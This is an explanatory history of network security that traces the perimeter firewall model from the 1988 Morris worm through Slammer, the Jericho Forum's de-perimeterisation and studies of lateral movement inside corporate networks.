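# From perimeter network security to zero-trust architecture

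## How firewalls came to guard a trusted inside, 1988 to 1999

Perimeter security protects an organisation's computers by filtering traffic at the boundary of its network and largely trusting whatever is inside. Its main tool is the firewall, a machine or program that passes or blocks network traffic according to rules. Companies, universities and government offices adopted this model in the 1990s, and for about twenty years it was what most people meant by network security. Zero trust has since displaced it in official guidance and in many large organisations, although firewalls still have a smaller role. Under zero trust, being on the internal network grants no access, and the system judges each request on the identity behind it, the device and the context.

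### Packets, ports and permissions

A computer sends a message over the internet by splitting it into packets, small units that travel independently, and the receiving computer puts them back together. Every packet carries the numeric addresses of the machines sending and receiving it. Most also carry a port number for each end, which identifies a program on that machine. By convention, a mail server uses port 25 and the remote-login service Telnet uses port 23. A stranger can try to break the program behind any open port. An organisation's internal network links its own machines and connects to the internet through one or a few routers, the devices that forward packets between networks.

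The vocabulary for deciding who may do what comes from the shared computers of the 1960s and 1970s. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, distinguishes authenticating, which is verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, from authorising, which is granting that person or program access to particular information. In its example, an airline's reservation agent and boarding agent use the same system, but only the boarding agent may print the passenger list. The password each agent types is a credential, as is anything else that proves identity to a computer, such as a key, certificate or token.

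The same paper lists eight design principles, three of which matter throughout this report. Least privilege gives every user and program only the permissions the job needs, which limits the damage from an error or a break-in. Complete mediation requires checking authority on every access to every object. Fail-safe defaults deny access unless a rule permits it. Saltzer and Schroeder pictured a wall around each object worth protecting, with a door and a guard who checks each caller. Firewall builders kept this design but drew the wall around a whole network, so complete mediation applied to traffic crossing the boundary but not to traffic within it.

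### The worm of November 1988

The internet of the 1980s had few such walls. It served researchers, and it grew from about 200 listed host computers in 1982 to about 20,000 in early 1987 and more than 60,000 in early 1989, according to *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO. Nobody managed the whole network. Each site looked after its own machines, often through a researcher who was also a part-time systems manager.

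On the evening of 2 November 1988, the Morris worm, a program written by the Cornell graduate student Robert Tappan Morris, began copying itself from machine to machine across this network. Spafford's *The Internet Worm Incident* describes how it got in. It exploited a debugging option in sendmail, the standard mail program, that let a remote caller submit commands in place of a recipient's address. It sent fingerd, a small directory service, more input than the program had room for, which changed what the program did next. It also guessed passwords by encrypting dictionary words and comparing the results with the encrypted passwords in a file that anyone on the machine could read. At some sites, this broke more than half the passwords.

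The worm's remaining method exploited trust between machines rather than a bug. Berkeley Unix, the operating system on the infected machines, let a user list other machines and accounts from which remote commands would run without a password. The worm read those lists on each machine it captured. People often set up this trust in both directions, so the listed machines were likely to trust the captured one too. GAO found that this method let the worm spread quickly through a local network once it had penetrated one computer there.

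Press accounts reported that the worm infected 6,000 computers. GAO traced that figure to an estimate that a tenth of the machines at MIT were infected, which someone then extrapolated to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who asked users directly estimated 1,000 to 3,000, which seems more accurate. The worm destroyed no files, but experts told GAO that a few changes to the program would have let it do so.

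Repairing the holes machine by machine was slow. Programmers at Berkeley posted patches within about a day, but many sites had trouble getting them because they had disconnected from the internet. More than a month later, several vendors had reportedly still not supplied fixes. Officials at one large manufacturer said that a single repair required about 12 patches for different machines and versions.

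### AT&T's gateway

AT&T's internal network escaped infection, and the reasons became an argument for guarding the boundary. *The Design of a Secure Internet Gateway* (Cheswick, 1990) describes the setup at Bell Laboratories, the company's research arm. AT&T's only official link to the internet was a machine named arpa. Cheswick's colleague Dave Presotto had turned off its packet forwarding, so outside machines could not reach inside ones directly. Staff reached the internet through a small program on arpa, which made the outside connection and relayed the data. Presotto had also rejected sendmail as too complicated and dangerous, and the team had removed the finger service, so arpa ran neither of the two programs whose bugs the worm exploited.

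Luck helped protect AT&T, which had a second, unguarded connection to the outside. Few machines at the far end had information about it, and their operators shut them down before the worm could cross. Cheswick also conceded that the worm could have spread to the machines behind arpa if it had infected arpa itself.

A sweep of 1,300 machines behind the gateway around the time of the worm found that more than 300 had at least one known security hole. Protecting the network at its edge had, by design, left the machines inside untested. Cheswick criticized the result as "a sort of crunchy shell around a soft, chewy center", a description that remained in use after the gateway was gone.

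His remedy, though, was a stronger perimeter. The replacement gateway used two machines joined by a private link, inet on the outside and r70 on the inside. The designers assumed an intruder might one day control inet completely, so r70 offered it only a connection to the mail port of approved machines, a logging service and a guarded login. To log in from outside, an employee typed a user name, received a random number, entered it into a calculator-sized device that cost about $50, and typed back the encrypted result. An eavesdropper who copied that exchange could not reuse it, because the next login would use a different number.

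The gateway slowed file transfers from 60–90 kilobits a second on inet itself to 9–44 through the relays. Cheswick thought this was an acceptable tradeoff. He worried more that employees might bring in infected programs, and that someone at a company as large as AT&T might quietly make another connection to the internet.

### The case for one strong gate

Cheswick and his Bell Labs colleague Steven Bellovin made the general argument in their 1994 book *Firewalls and Internet Security*, which Yee, in a review, called the first to deal specifically with the security of whole networks. By then the internet had some two million registered hosts. They observe in the preface that a dial-up modem typically offers a caller only a login prompt, whereas a networked computer offers many services at once, several of them written on the assumption that the network would stay small. An organisation's machines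 also need to trust one another to some extent, but the network can often be arranged so that only one of them has to be exposed to the outside.

Some engineers objected that the machines themselves should be secured, since intruders want the machines and the data on them. Cheswick and Bellovin's *Introduction* (1994) agrees that these are the targets but argues, in a mock proof, that no one could secure them directly. All programs have bugs, and large programs have more than their share, so an exposed machine should run as few programs as possible, and small ones. Most machines cannot meet that requirement and still be useful to their owners, so they must sit behind one that can. A firewall machine needs no games, no convenient remote-login features and hardly any user accounts. A professional also looks after it, whereas a physicist with a workstation reasonably has priorities other than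 security.

Figures from the time support this argument. One study had cracked about 25% of the passwords it tested. At that rate, a machine with 16 accounts has a 99% chance of having at least one weak password (1 − 0.75¹⁶). The same arithmetic applies to the Bell Labs sweep, which found 300 of 1,300 machines open to a known hole. An intruder who tested ten of them at random would have about a 93% chance of finding a way in. A company with a gateway has to secure only that one machine, and the authors considered $30,000 of hardware cheap insurance for a large firm.

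The weakness of this argument is that one mistake at the gateway is enough to let attackers in. Cheswick and Bellovin described such a mistake of their own. When one of their gateways failed on a holiday weekend, an operator created a "guest" account without a password so that an expert could repair the gateway, and nobody remembered to delete the account. University students found it within a day. The administrators noticed only when the students set off an alarm on another gateway.

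The idea spread quickly anyway. Ranum (1992), who worked at the computer maker Digital, held in *A Network Firewall* that connecting a private corporate network to the internet without this kind of gateway was unacceptable. NIST, the US standards institute, published its own introduction to firewalls, *Keeping Your Site Comfortably Secure* (December 1994).

### How a firewall decides

The simplest firewall is a packet filter, a list of rules in a router. The router compares each arriving packet with the rules from top to bottom and applies the first one that matches. The rules below adapt examples from Cheswick and Bellovin's chapter *Firewall Gateways* (1994) for an imaginary small company. The company's internal addresses all begin with 192.0.2, and its mail server is 192.0.2.10. The router applies these rules to packets arriving from the internet.

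| Rule | From | To | Destination port | Further condition | Action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | any inside address | anywhere | any | none | block |
| 2 | 198.51.100.7 | anywhere | any | none | block |
| 3 | anywhere | 192.0.2.10 | 25 (mail) | none | allow |
| 4 | anywhere | any inside address | any | carries the ACK mark | allow |
| 5 | anywhere | anywhere | any | none | block |

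Rule 1 catches forged packets, since a packet arriving from outside cannot legitimately have an inside address. Rule 2 blocks a site that has been sending far too much mail. Rule 4 lets in replies to connections that employees have opened. This is possible because TCP, the protocol that carries most internet conversations, puts a mark called ACK on almost every packet except the one that opens a connection. Rule 5 is the fail-safe default, which the chapter states as "all that is not expressly permitted is prohibited".

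Suppose a stranger at 203.0.113.5 opens a connection to port 25 on the mail machine. The packet doesn't match rules 1 or 2, but it matches rule 3, so it passes.

A second packet from outside is also bound for port 25 on the mail machine, but its sender has forged its source address as 192.0.2.20. Rule 1 drops it. Without that rule, rule 3 would let the packet in, and the mail machine could not tell from the address that the packet had come from outside.

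The third packet tries to open a Telnet connection from port 25 on the sender's machine to an employee's machine, 192.0.2.30. No earlier rule matches it, so rule 5 blocks it. The sender chose port 25 to exploit a common mistake. An administrator who wants staff to be able to send mail may write a rule that admits anything coming from port 25, since replies from outside mail servers come from that port. But the owner of an outside machine decides what runs on its port 25, so such a rule opens every inside machine to anyone who connects from that port. Mistakes like this were a large part of why Cheswick and Bellovin disliked relying on packet filters.

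Rule 4 also has a gap, because a stranger can set the ACK mark on any packet, and the filter, which checks each packet separately, will pass it. Safety then depends on the inside machine discarding packets that belong to no conversation. UDP, a simpler protocol, has no such mark, so the filter cannot tell a reply from an intrusion, and the chapter advises blocking nearly all UDP traffic.

The solution is for the filter to keep a table of open connections and admit an incoming packet only if it matches an entry. This blocks a forged ACK but can let in a UDP reply if an inside machine has just sent the matching query. Engineers call this stateful inspection, and Ingham and Forrest classify it in *Network Firewalls* as packet filtering with state.

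Keeping track of connections doesn't help with the first packet, which rule 3 let through. That packet could begin an ordinary email or the worm's attack on sendmail, and its addresses and ports would be the same either way. An application gateway deals with this by handling the service itself. For mail, a program on the gateway accepts the whole message, closes the outside connection, and delivers the message inward over a new one. The program can log the transfer, check the contents or refuse them. But each service needs its own relay program and often altered software on employees' machines. A circuit gateway is a simpler compromise that copies data between an inside and an outside connection without examining it. *A Toolkit and Methods for Internet Firewalls* presents the choice between filtering and relaying as a tradeoff between service and isolation.

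Larger sites combined the two by putting the gateway on its own small buffer network, called the demilitarised zone or DMZ, with a filter on either side. The outer filter protected the gateway from the internet, and the inner filter protected the company's network if an intruder took over the gateway.

An organisation with offices in two cities had two internal networks separated by a public one. *Firewall Gateways* describes how to join them with a tunnel. Equipment at one site encrypts each packet and wraps it in another, and equipment at the other site unwraps and decrypts it, then releases it as if it had never left the internal network. This is the idea behind the virtual private network, or VPN. A VPN can also place a single remote computer on the internal network, wherever that computer is.

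### Four assumptions

This protection depends on four conditions. Cheswick and Bellovin knew that none of them held perfectly, and they supplied most of the counterexamples.

1. All traffic passes the gate. This is the first part of their definition of a firewall, and AT&T's second link in 1988 violated it. So did a stranger case at Bell Labs. One of the authors reached the internet by accident from a workstation whose only direct line to the gateway's network had its transmitting wires cut. It turned out that somebody had attached another router there for experiments, and a route to the outside had spread from it through the company's internal networks. Elsewhere an intruder came in through a bank of modems and attacked a firewall from behind.

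2. Insiders are benign. Keromytis and Prevelakis, in *Designing Firewalls*, call it a key assumption of the model that everyone on the protected network is trusted, because the firewall never sees traffic between inside machines. "Everyone" has to include the programs that people run and any machine that an intruder has already taken. Cheswick and Bellovin recommended further firewalls around sensitive departments, and AT&T had some. In 1999 Bellovin went further and proposed putting the filter on every host.

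3. Location indicates identity. Rule 1 in the table can establish that a packet with an inside address did start inside. It cannot establish who sent it. The trusted-host lists that the worm exploited treated those two facts as one.

4. The gate can tell what traffic is. A port number is a convention, and two people who agree to ignore it can hide anything. Cheswick and Bellovin had reports of users carrying whole network connections inside Telnet sessions and even inside name-lookup messages. Reading the contents helps only if the gateway's authors know what to look for. A sendmail bug made public in 1993 lay in the header lines of messages, which their own mail gateway passed along almost unread.

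In 1994 an administrator could reasonably treat such failures as exceptions to track down. The authors called unauthorised tunnels a management problem rather than a technical one.

### Kerberos, which did without a trusted network

MIT could not make the second or the third assumption, and had stopped trying to before the worm appeared. Its Project Athena gave students several hundred workstations on a campus network. Neuman and Steiner explain in *Authentication of Unknown Entities on an Insecure Network of Untrusted Workstations* that whoever sat at a workstation had complete control of it. The staff did not even keep the administrator's password secret.

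*Kerberos* (Steiner, Neuman and Schiller, 1988) describes three ways for a service to handle users' identities on a network like Athena's. The service can rely on the user's machine to have checked the user. It can make the machine prove its own identity, usually by its address, and then trust what it reports about the user. Or it can require the user to prove their identity to each service separately. Only the last made sense at Athena, and the Kerberos system implemented it.

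A login begins when the workstation sends the user's name to a central authentication server. The server creates a temporary key and a ticket, and encrypts its reply with a key derived from the user's password, which it has on record. The workstation asks the user for the password, uses it to decrypt the reply, and erases it. The password never crosses the network. To use a service such as mail, the workstation presents its ticket to a ticket-granting server and receives a second ticket, valid only for that service and encrypted with a key that the service holds. It sends this ticket to the service with a newly encrypted note giving the user's name, the workstation's address and the time. The service decrypts both and compares them. A thief who copies the messages from the network cannot make a new note without the temporary key, and the old one expires within minutes. The user can also require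 the service to prove its identity.

The address is one of the things compared, but it is never sufficient by itself. From January 1987 Kerberos was Athena's only means of authenticating 5,000 users on 650 workstations and 65 servers. Spafford called it a promising replacement for the trusted logins through which the worm had spread. Kohl, Neuman and Ts'o report in *The Evolution of the Kerberos Authentication Service* that many other organisations adopted it.

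Kerberos had limits that its designers acknowledged. It verified users' identities but left each service to decide what they could do. An attacker could alter the login program on a public workstation to record passwords. Anyone who stole a ticket and its key could use them until the ticket expired, which could take eight hours. When Kerberos authentication failed, Athena's remote-login program fell back on the old trusted-host lists.

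The programming work Kerberos required probably held it back more than any of these. Programmers had to change both ends of every application that used it, while a packet filter protected thousands of machines without changes to their software. Some sites used Kerberos at the gateway itself. *Firewall Gateways* describes a design by Ganesan in which a Kerberos server authenticates each outside caller before the gateway connects the call to an inside machine. According to the chapter, anyone who broke into that server could impersonate any caller to the firewall.

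## Laptops, web traffic and business partners cross the boundary, 1999 to 2009

The firewall's designers had treated unguarded connections and hidden traffic as exceptions that an administrator could track down. From about 1999, these exceptions became part of ordinary work. Employees took their computers home, suppliers needed access to company systems, and new programs sent data that a filter could not distinguish from web browsing. As a result, three assumptions of the perimeter model no longer held: that all traffic passes through the firewall, that location indicates identity, and that the firewall can identify the traffic it handles.

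### New ways in

An employee may use a laptop behind the company firewall during the day and on a home or hotel connection in the evening. If a worm infects the laptop there, the employee may connect it to the internal network the next morning, where no firewall separates it from the other machines. RISI's *Online Incident Database*, a list of computer failures at industrial sites, includes a 2003 case in the British petroleum industry in which an infected laptop shut down a control system. The risk grows quickly with the number of laptops. If a company has 500 and each has an independent 1% chance of bringing back an infection in a given month, the chance that at least one does is above 99%.

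The VPN created the same problem without the trip to the office, because it gives a remote computer full access to the inside network, as Bellovin pointed out in *Distributed Firewalls* (1999). His example was a telecommuter who uses one machine for both the company's tunnel and the ordinary internet. While the tunnel is off, the company's firewall does not protect that machine. When the tunnel is on, anything that has broken into the machine can reach the company's network. The company could route all the telecommuter's browsing through the tunnel and back out through its own firewall, but this was inefficient and often against corporate guidelines.

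Wireless access let people join a company's internal network without entering the building. An employee could plug a cheap wireless access point into an office socket, and anyone within radio range could then try to connect. *Implementing a Distributed Firewall* (Ioannidis, Keromytis and colleagues, 2000) listed wireless, tunnels and dial-up lines as ways anybody could now open an entry point without the administrator's knowledge. It also mentioned visitors, who count as insiders by location once they connect a laptop to the company's network.

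Companies opened other routes deliberately. For *The de-perimeterisation of information security*, Spencer and Pizio (2023) interviewed security chiefs who had worked through this period. Paul Dorey, who held that job at Barclays and later at BP, said that staff needed access to systems outside the company and outsiders needed access to systems inside it. Oil companies had to exchange data with the firms that surveyed the seabed or maintained the rigs, and their employees sometimes worked on another company's premises. Connecting two companies' internal networks in this way makes each company's security depend on the other's.

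### Slammer at Davis-Besse

In January 2003, the Slammer worm reached a nuclear power plant in Ohio through one such link. Slammer attacked Microsoft's database program, SQL Server. The whole worm fitted into a single UDP packet sent to port 1434, so an infected machine could send copies to random addresses as fast as its connection allowed, without waiting for replies. It infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines on the internet within 10 minutes, and at least 75,000 in all, according to *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003). It carried no instructions to damage anything, but the flood of copies choked networks.

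The Davis-Besse plant's network connected to the corporate network of its operator, FirstEnergy. A firewall between the corporate network and the outside blocked port 1434, but a consultant who supplied software for one of the company's servers had a T1, a leased telephone line, that joined the corporate network behind the firewall. In *Potential Vulnerability of Plant Computer Network to Worm Infection* (NRC, 2003), the US nuclear regulator traced Slammer from an infected server at the consultant's company, across the T1 into FirstEnergy's corporate network, and from there to the plant.

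Computers at the plant began to slow down in the morning. By 4:50 p.m. the plant had lost its Safety Parameter Display System, which shows operators the plant's most important readings, and the display stayed down for 4 hours and 50 minutes. The plant process computer failed by 5:13 p.m. and stayed down for 6 hours and 9 minutes. The NRC judged the event not significant because the plant's control and protection functions kept working. Poulsen (2003) added in *US warns nuke plants of worm threat* that an analogue backup to the display survived and that the reactor had been offline since early 2002, when workers found a hole in the reactor head. Markey (2003), a member of Congress, replied in a letter to the NRC that future worms "will not be polite enough to attack only defueled plants".

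In a February 2002 order, the NRC had warned FirstEnergy and other plant operators about outside connections that bypass network protection. The company's IT staff handled the order but did not tell the plant's computer engineers what they were doing about it. The engineers also did not know that Microsoft had released a patch for the SQL Server flaw in July 2002, six months before the worm appeared.

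The plant's firewall had a correct rule for blocking Slammer, but the worm's packets never reached the firewall. Afterwards the plant required its network staff to document every external connection, installed the patch, and put a second firewall between the corporate network and the plant. Noble (2003), in *Request to Approve Proposed Cyber Security Standard*, told the industry that Slammer had left two other electricity organisations unable to control their power systems from their main control centres for several hours, although no customers lost service.

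### Traffic the firewall could not read

Slammer was easy to filter once people knew about it, because few organisations needed port 1434 for anything important. Many sites blocked the port within an hour, but by then the worm had infected almost every machine it could. Moore and colleagues pointed out that if a worm had used port 80, the port for web traffic, blocking that port could have done more harm than the worm.

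Software developers had good reason to use port 80. A firewall that blocks everything not expressly permitted also blocks any new program that uses its own port, so the program's maker has to persuade each customer's administrator to add a rule. Packaging the program's messages as web requests is simpler, because nearly every firewall already lets those out.

The imaginary company's packet filter, described earlier, shows why this works. A program on an employee's machine, 192.0.2.30, opens a connection to port 80 on an outside machine, 203.0.113.5. The outside machine's replies carry the ACK mark, so rule 4 admits them. A stateful filter would also admit them, because the connection is in its table. Both filters pass the exchange as web browsing, but it could equally be a file transfer, a remote-control session, or a stranger sending commands to malicious software that the employee installed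 by mistake. Only a gateway that reads the contents has a chance of telling these apart.

Encryption made it much harder for firewalls to read the contents of traffic. The usual encryption for web traffic hides the contents of a connection but leaves the addresses and port numbers visible, so a packet filter still works but an application gateway cannot inspect the contents. IPsec, a standard for encrypting packets, can hide the port numbers too. Bellovin noted that the firewall generally does not have the keys. An administrator could forbid encrypted traffic, but that would expose the company's data to eavesdroppers. Ioannidis and colleagues concluded that administrators who allowed encrypted traffic were placing considerable trust in their users.

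Smartphones and cloud services, which spread towards the end of the decade, moved some work off the company's network. A phone with a mobile data connection does not need that network, and a company that rents its mail service keeps its messages on the provider's machines. When an employee reads this mail over the phone's mobile connection, no traffic crosses the company's boundary, so the firewall has nothing to filter. Dobson and Hietala (2013), of the standards body The Open Group, listed employees' own devices and all forms of cloud computing among the areas where the loss of the boundary was an established fact.

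### Rule sets too complex to manage

Each new partner link or branch network also required more firewall rules, and administrators were already struggling with the ones they had. Paul Simmonds, a former security chief at AstraZeneca, told Spencer and Pizio that the company had 137,000 active addresses inside its perimeter and some 2,500 undocumented firewall rules.

Companies keep their rule sets secret, so for years there was only anecdotal evidence that others were in the same position. *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors* (Wool, 2004) provided the first counts. Avishai Wool, a computer scientist at Tel Aviv University, checked 37 Check Point firewall rule sets from 2000 and 2001 for 12 mistakes. Nine of the mistakes each appeared in more than half the firewalls. Almost 80% of the firewalls both let any service in from outside and allowed people to log in to the firewall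 itself over insecure connections. Only one firewall had just one error.

Wool also scored each rule set's complexity by adding the number of rules, the number of named objects (machines and groups that the rules can refer to), and the number of possible pairs of the firewall's network connections. An average firewall in the sample had 144 rules, 968 named objects and about four connections, which form six pairs, so it would score 1,118. The best-fitting formula, ln(score) + 1.5, predicts about 8.5 of the 12 possible errors for this firewall. Every firewall with three errors or fewer scored below 100.

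Wool (2010), in *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors*, repeated the exercise with 84 rule sets from 2003 to 2005, 54 from Check Point firewalls and 30 from Cisco's, using a new list of 36 errors that applied to both makes. More than 60% of the firewalls had a rule allowing some machines to use any service to any destination, and 42% let in Microsoft's file-sharing services, which many worms had used to spread. More complex rule sets still tended to have more errors. On a revised complexity scale that suited both makes, a score of 1,000 corresponded to about 14 errors and a score of 10,000 to about 22. The first study had found fewer errors on newer versions of the software, apparently because the default settings had improved. The second found no such trend in the rules that administrators wrote themselves.

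Both samples are small, and they probably overrepresent badly run firewalls, since they came from organisations that paid to have their rules audited. Wool co-founded the company that sold the auditing software. He did not know what each organisation intended its rules to do, so he counted breaches of general good practice, a few of which a careful administrator could have made safe with other rules. The link with complexity is harder to attribute to how the firewalls were selected, because it appeared in both studies and in both makes. Longer lists may contain more bad rules partly because they contain more rules, but a single bad rule can be enough to let an intruder in.

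Wool cited Slammer's success as further evidence of poor configuration. Poor configuration may explain many of the infections, but at Davis-Besse the firewall rule was correct and the worm entered over a line that the rule didn't cover. An organisation's defences could therefore fail because it had too many rules to understand or because no rule covered one of its lines. For the first problem, Wool advised giving each new network its own small firewall instead of attaching it to the main one.

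### A firewall on every machine

Bellovin's 1999 proposal, the distributed firewall, went further in that direction and addressed both problems. Administrators still write one policy for the whole organisation. Software converts the policy into a file and sends the file to every machine through the system that installs updates. Each machine then checks its own traffic against the file. It identifies other machines by their certificates, which are signed files that tie a name to a cryptographic key, rather than by their position in the network. IPsec verifies that the sender of a packet holds the right key. The table below adapts Bellovin's sample policy. Machines drop any traffic it does not allow.

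| Who may connect | To what | For which service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| anyone | the machine with the mail gateway's certificate | mail |
| the machine with the mail gateway's certificate | any machine with a company certificate | mail |
| the time server, identified by its address | any machine with a company certificate | setting the clock |
| any machine with a company certificate | anywhere, as an outgoing call | any |

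Suppose a worm has taken over one employee's computer and tries to attack the mail program on a colleague's. An ordinary firewall can't stop the attack because the packets don't pass through it. Under the distributed design, the colleague's computer checks the sender's certificate, finds that it doesn't belong to the mail gateway, and drops the packets. Bellovin made an exception for the time server because setting the clock carries little risk and has its own protection.

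Filtering at the destination also closes some of the gaps in packet filters. A computer records the queries it sends, so it can reject forged UDP replies. An employee's laptop has the same protection in a hotel as in the office. A visitor's laptop gets no access, even when plugged into an office socket, because it has no certificate. Certificates can also carry a version number. When the company patches a serious bug, it can issue new certificates with the patch, and its other machines will treat any unpatched computer as an outsider.

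With this design, FirstEnergy's database servers would have rejected Slammer whichever line it arrived on, unless the policy had allowed the consultant's server to use port 1434. But Bellovin acknowledged several weaknesses in the design. A user who controls a computer can switch off its filter. Detecting an attack is harder when each machine has evidence of only its own part of it. A certificate proves which machine is connecting but not who is operating it, so an intruder who took control of the mail gateway could still reach the mail program on every computer in the company.

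The main obstacle was that few machines used IPsec. Ioannidis and colleagues built a working version for OpenBSD, a Unix operating system, and let it identify machines by address where IPsec was missing. In those cases it was no more secure than a packet filter.

### The Jericho Forum

The next challenge to the perimeter came from companies that bought security products. The Jericho Forum, named after the biblical city whose walls fell down, was a group of corporate security chiefs, most of them in Britain. Its founders worked for companies such as Royal Mail, BP, Standard Chartered and the chemicals firm ICI. Spencer and Pizio date its formal start to 2003, and by 2004 it was campaigning publicly for de-perimeterisation. The group used this word for both the loss of a usable network boundary and the design of security without one.

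Jon Measham of Royal Mail had coined the term in a 2001 research paper. One of his examples was a cash machine that stains its banknotes with ink if someone breaks in. The stained notes are worth little to a thief, so the machine needs less armour and the bank can put it in more places. Encrypting a file has a similar effect, because an intruder who copies the file cannot read it without the key.

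The founders had commercial motives as well. Dorey recalled that a private link to a new country might take a year to arrive, while the internet was already there. The founders also believed that perimeter thinking was keeping suppliers from developing the products they needed, and they used their budgets to encourage that development. Simmonds summed up the offer to suppliers as "If you build it, we will buy it".

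Nick Bleech, who ran information security at Rolls-Royce, wrote the Forum's principles, which it called commandments. *Jericho Forum Commandments*, the May 2007 version, lists eleven. The first calls for protection that suits the asset at risk. It says that boundary firewalls "may continue to provide basic network protection", but individual systems and data will need to protect themselves. The fifth requires every device to be able to maintain its security policy on an untrusted network, whether that is a hotel's or the company's own.

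The third commandment, "Assume context at your peril", concerns software that is safe only in the environment its makers assumed. In *The engineer of change*, Bleech gave Condon the example of a system that sends passwords unencrypted because everyone assumes the network is secure. Under the eighth commandment, an organisation should be able to accept a partner's checks on its own employees, so that those employees do not need separate accounts. The ninth ties access to attributes of the data itself, which can travel with a file when it leaves the building. The level of trust can still vary with location under the sixth commandment, as well as with the user's role and the risk of the transaction.

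Much of the technology already existed as separate components. The design in *The Jericho Forum* (Olovsson and Bodley-Scott, 2005) won the group's competition. Every system in the network defended itself, while shared services checked identities and permissions. The design used existing standards, including Kerberos and IPsec. One of its solutions for old servers that nobody could modify was to put hardware in front of them to do the checking. Bleech wanted software makers to adopt XACML, a common language for access rules, but only a few had done so.

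Many users thought the Forum was telling them to throw away their firewalls and rely on encryption. Bleech told Condon that they considered this "baloney", because it implied that something that seemed to work was wrong. Bellovin had already given the strongest reasons to keep firewalls. Most security problems come from bugs, which neither encryption nor authentication prevents. Nine of the 13 warnings issued in 1998 by CERT, a US centre for computer security incidents, concerned overlong input, the flaw that the Morris worm had exploited in fingerd. A firewall keeps most strangers from reaching buggy programs, and it may be the only protection for an old application that no one can rewrite.

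The Forum replied that it was describing a change that had already happened, whether or not companies wanted it. Bleech constantly received requests to connect Rolls-Royce to other companies' networks, and the company had decided it could no longer rely on concentric zones with the most valuable data in the middle. Simmonds compared the border to a sieve that still kept out amateur attackers and floods of junk traffic, but few of the more serious threats. Both sides would have kept the firewall as a coarse filter, but they differed over how much the machines behind it should depend on it. The Davis-Besse case supports the Forum on that point, because the unpatched servers had no defence once the worm was inside, although the plant's repairs included another firewall.

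Some critics also said the ideas were old ones repackaged, and Bleech accepted this. Spencer and Pizio add that the perimeter's advocates had been less naive than later accounts suggest, and that the Forum presented the experience of global corporations as the future of all business. A firm with one office and no network links to partners had less reason to change quickly.

The Jericho Forum closed on 1 November 2013. Dobson and Hietala wrote that it had decided to "declare success" because the whole industry now understood de-perimeterisation. The Forum was assessing its own success, based on how people thought about security rather than how they had built their networks. By then, Google was replacing its trusted internal network in a project called BeyondCorp.

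## Intruders who spread inside the network, 2009 to 2015

The perimeter model treats anyone who controls a machine inside the network, or logs in with an employee's password, as an insider. Between 2009 and 2015, outsiders entered the networks of Google, the retailer Target and the US government's personnel office in this way, then spread inside them with little resistance. These intrusions undermined the remaining one of the model's four assumptions, that insiders are benign. It had seemed the safest of the four because a company could vet its employees and dismiss the few who stole from it.

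### The odds of a foothold

A foothold is the first machine or account that an intruder controls inside a network. Suppose that each of n machines has the same probability p of being compromised in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that an intruder gains a foothold that year is then 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.001, it is about 1% for 10 machines, 63% for 1,000 and over 99.99% for 10,000. Even if an organisation with 10,000 machines cut p to a tenth of that value, its chance of a foothold would still be about 63%.

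Compromises of real machines are correlated, because the machines run the same software and their users receive the same malicious emails. In the extreme case, where one flaw exposes either all 1,000 machines or none, an intruder has only a 0.1% chance of getting in, but would then have access to all 1,000. The formula also uses the same probability p for every machine, although an intruder can look for the weakest one and try again after a failure. Even with these corrections, a large organisation cannot safely assume that nobody has got in.

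### From one machine to every account

Once an intruder is inside, the damage depends on lateral movement, the spread from the first machine or account to others. The Morris worm had spread this way through lists of trusted machines. Later intruders could use the credentials that ordinary logins leave on a machine, such as Kerberos tickets. At MIT, a stolen ticket usually exposed one student's files, but in a company it may belong to a technician with administrative rights (permission to install software and change settings) on hundreds of machines.

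The imaginary company from the firewall example might lose its network in four stages.

| The intruder controls | Which leads to |
| --- | --- |
| one employee's machine | the account of a support technician who has logged in to it |
| the technician's account | the 200 machines that the technician maintains |
| one of those machines, where a directory administrator is logged in | the administrator's account |
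| the directory server | every account in the company |

The directory server holds the list of accounts, their permissions and the keys that verify them. Whoever controls it can create accounts or act as any employee. None of this traffic has to cross the firewall, and each login uses a genuine credential. Intruders still use this method. The security company SpecterOps (2025) describes how a group called Storm-0501 repeatedly stole credentials and moved further into the network until it had the powers of a directory administrator, and then crossed into the victim's cloud accounts.

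### Heat-ray

How far an intruder can spread depends on thousands of separate decisions about who may administer which machine. In *Heat-ray*, Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009), who all worked at Microsoft, combined those decisions for a large, unnamed organisation. They used 8.5 days of records from March 2007, covering 197,631 machines, 91,563 accounts and 62,725 security groups, which are lists of accounts that share permissions.

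They turned the records into a graph, with an arrow from one item to another wherever control of the first gives control of the second. A machine has an arrow to each account that logged in to it. An account has arrows to the groups it belongs to and the machines it administers, and a group has arrows to the machines that its members may administer. If a chain of arrows leads from one machine to another, an intruder on the first can probably take over the second. The graph had about 4.5 million arrows.

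The researchers randomly picked 1,000 machines that somebody had logged in to and followed the arrows outward from each. From 981 of them, an intruder could reach more than 1,000 others.

This count assumes that anyone who has used a machine will use it again, which favours the intruder. The researchers therefore repeated the calculation on 100 machines, assuming instead that tickets disappear immediately after login and that no login recurs outside the recorded days. The median intruder still reached more than 700 machines within a day and more than 1,000 within four days. The study calculated these routes without attacking any machines, so internal firewalls might have blocked some of them. It covered only one organisation, but Dunagan and colleagues expected others to be similar because granting extra rights is often the easiest way to complete an administrative task.

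The researchers' remedy was Heat-ray, software that searches for a small set of arrows whose removal would separate many pairs of machines. It estimates the value of removing an arrow by counting the shortest paths that run through it, and learns from an administrator's answers which removals would stop people from doing their jobs. Over ten rounds it proposed 9,000 changes. The researchers accepted 1,745, using guidelines based on their work with the organisation's administrators. The whole process took less than three hours.

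In the first round, 78 changes cut the number of dangerous starting points from 981 to 453. Nine of these took administrative rights away from overly large groups, some with thousands of members. The other 69 altered automated scripts that had been logging in to many machines with a powerful account. Later rounds mostly restricted where powerful accounts could log in. After ten rounds, 41 of 1,000 sampled machines still gave an intruder a path to more than 1,000 others. Simpler rules, which targeted the groups and accounts with the most connections, left more than 240 such machines.

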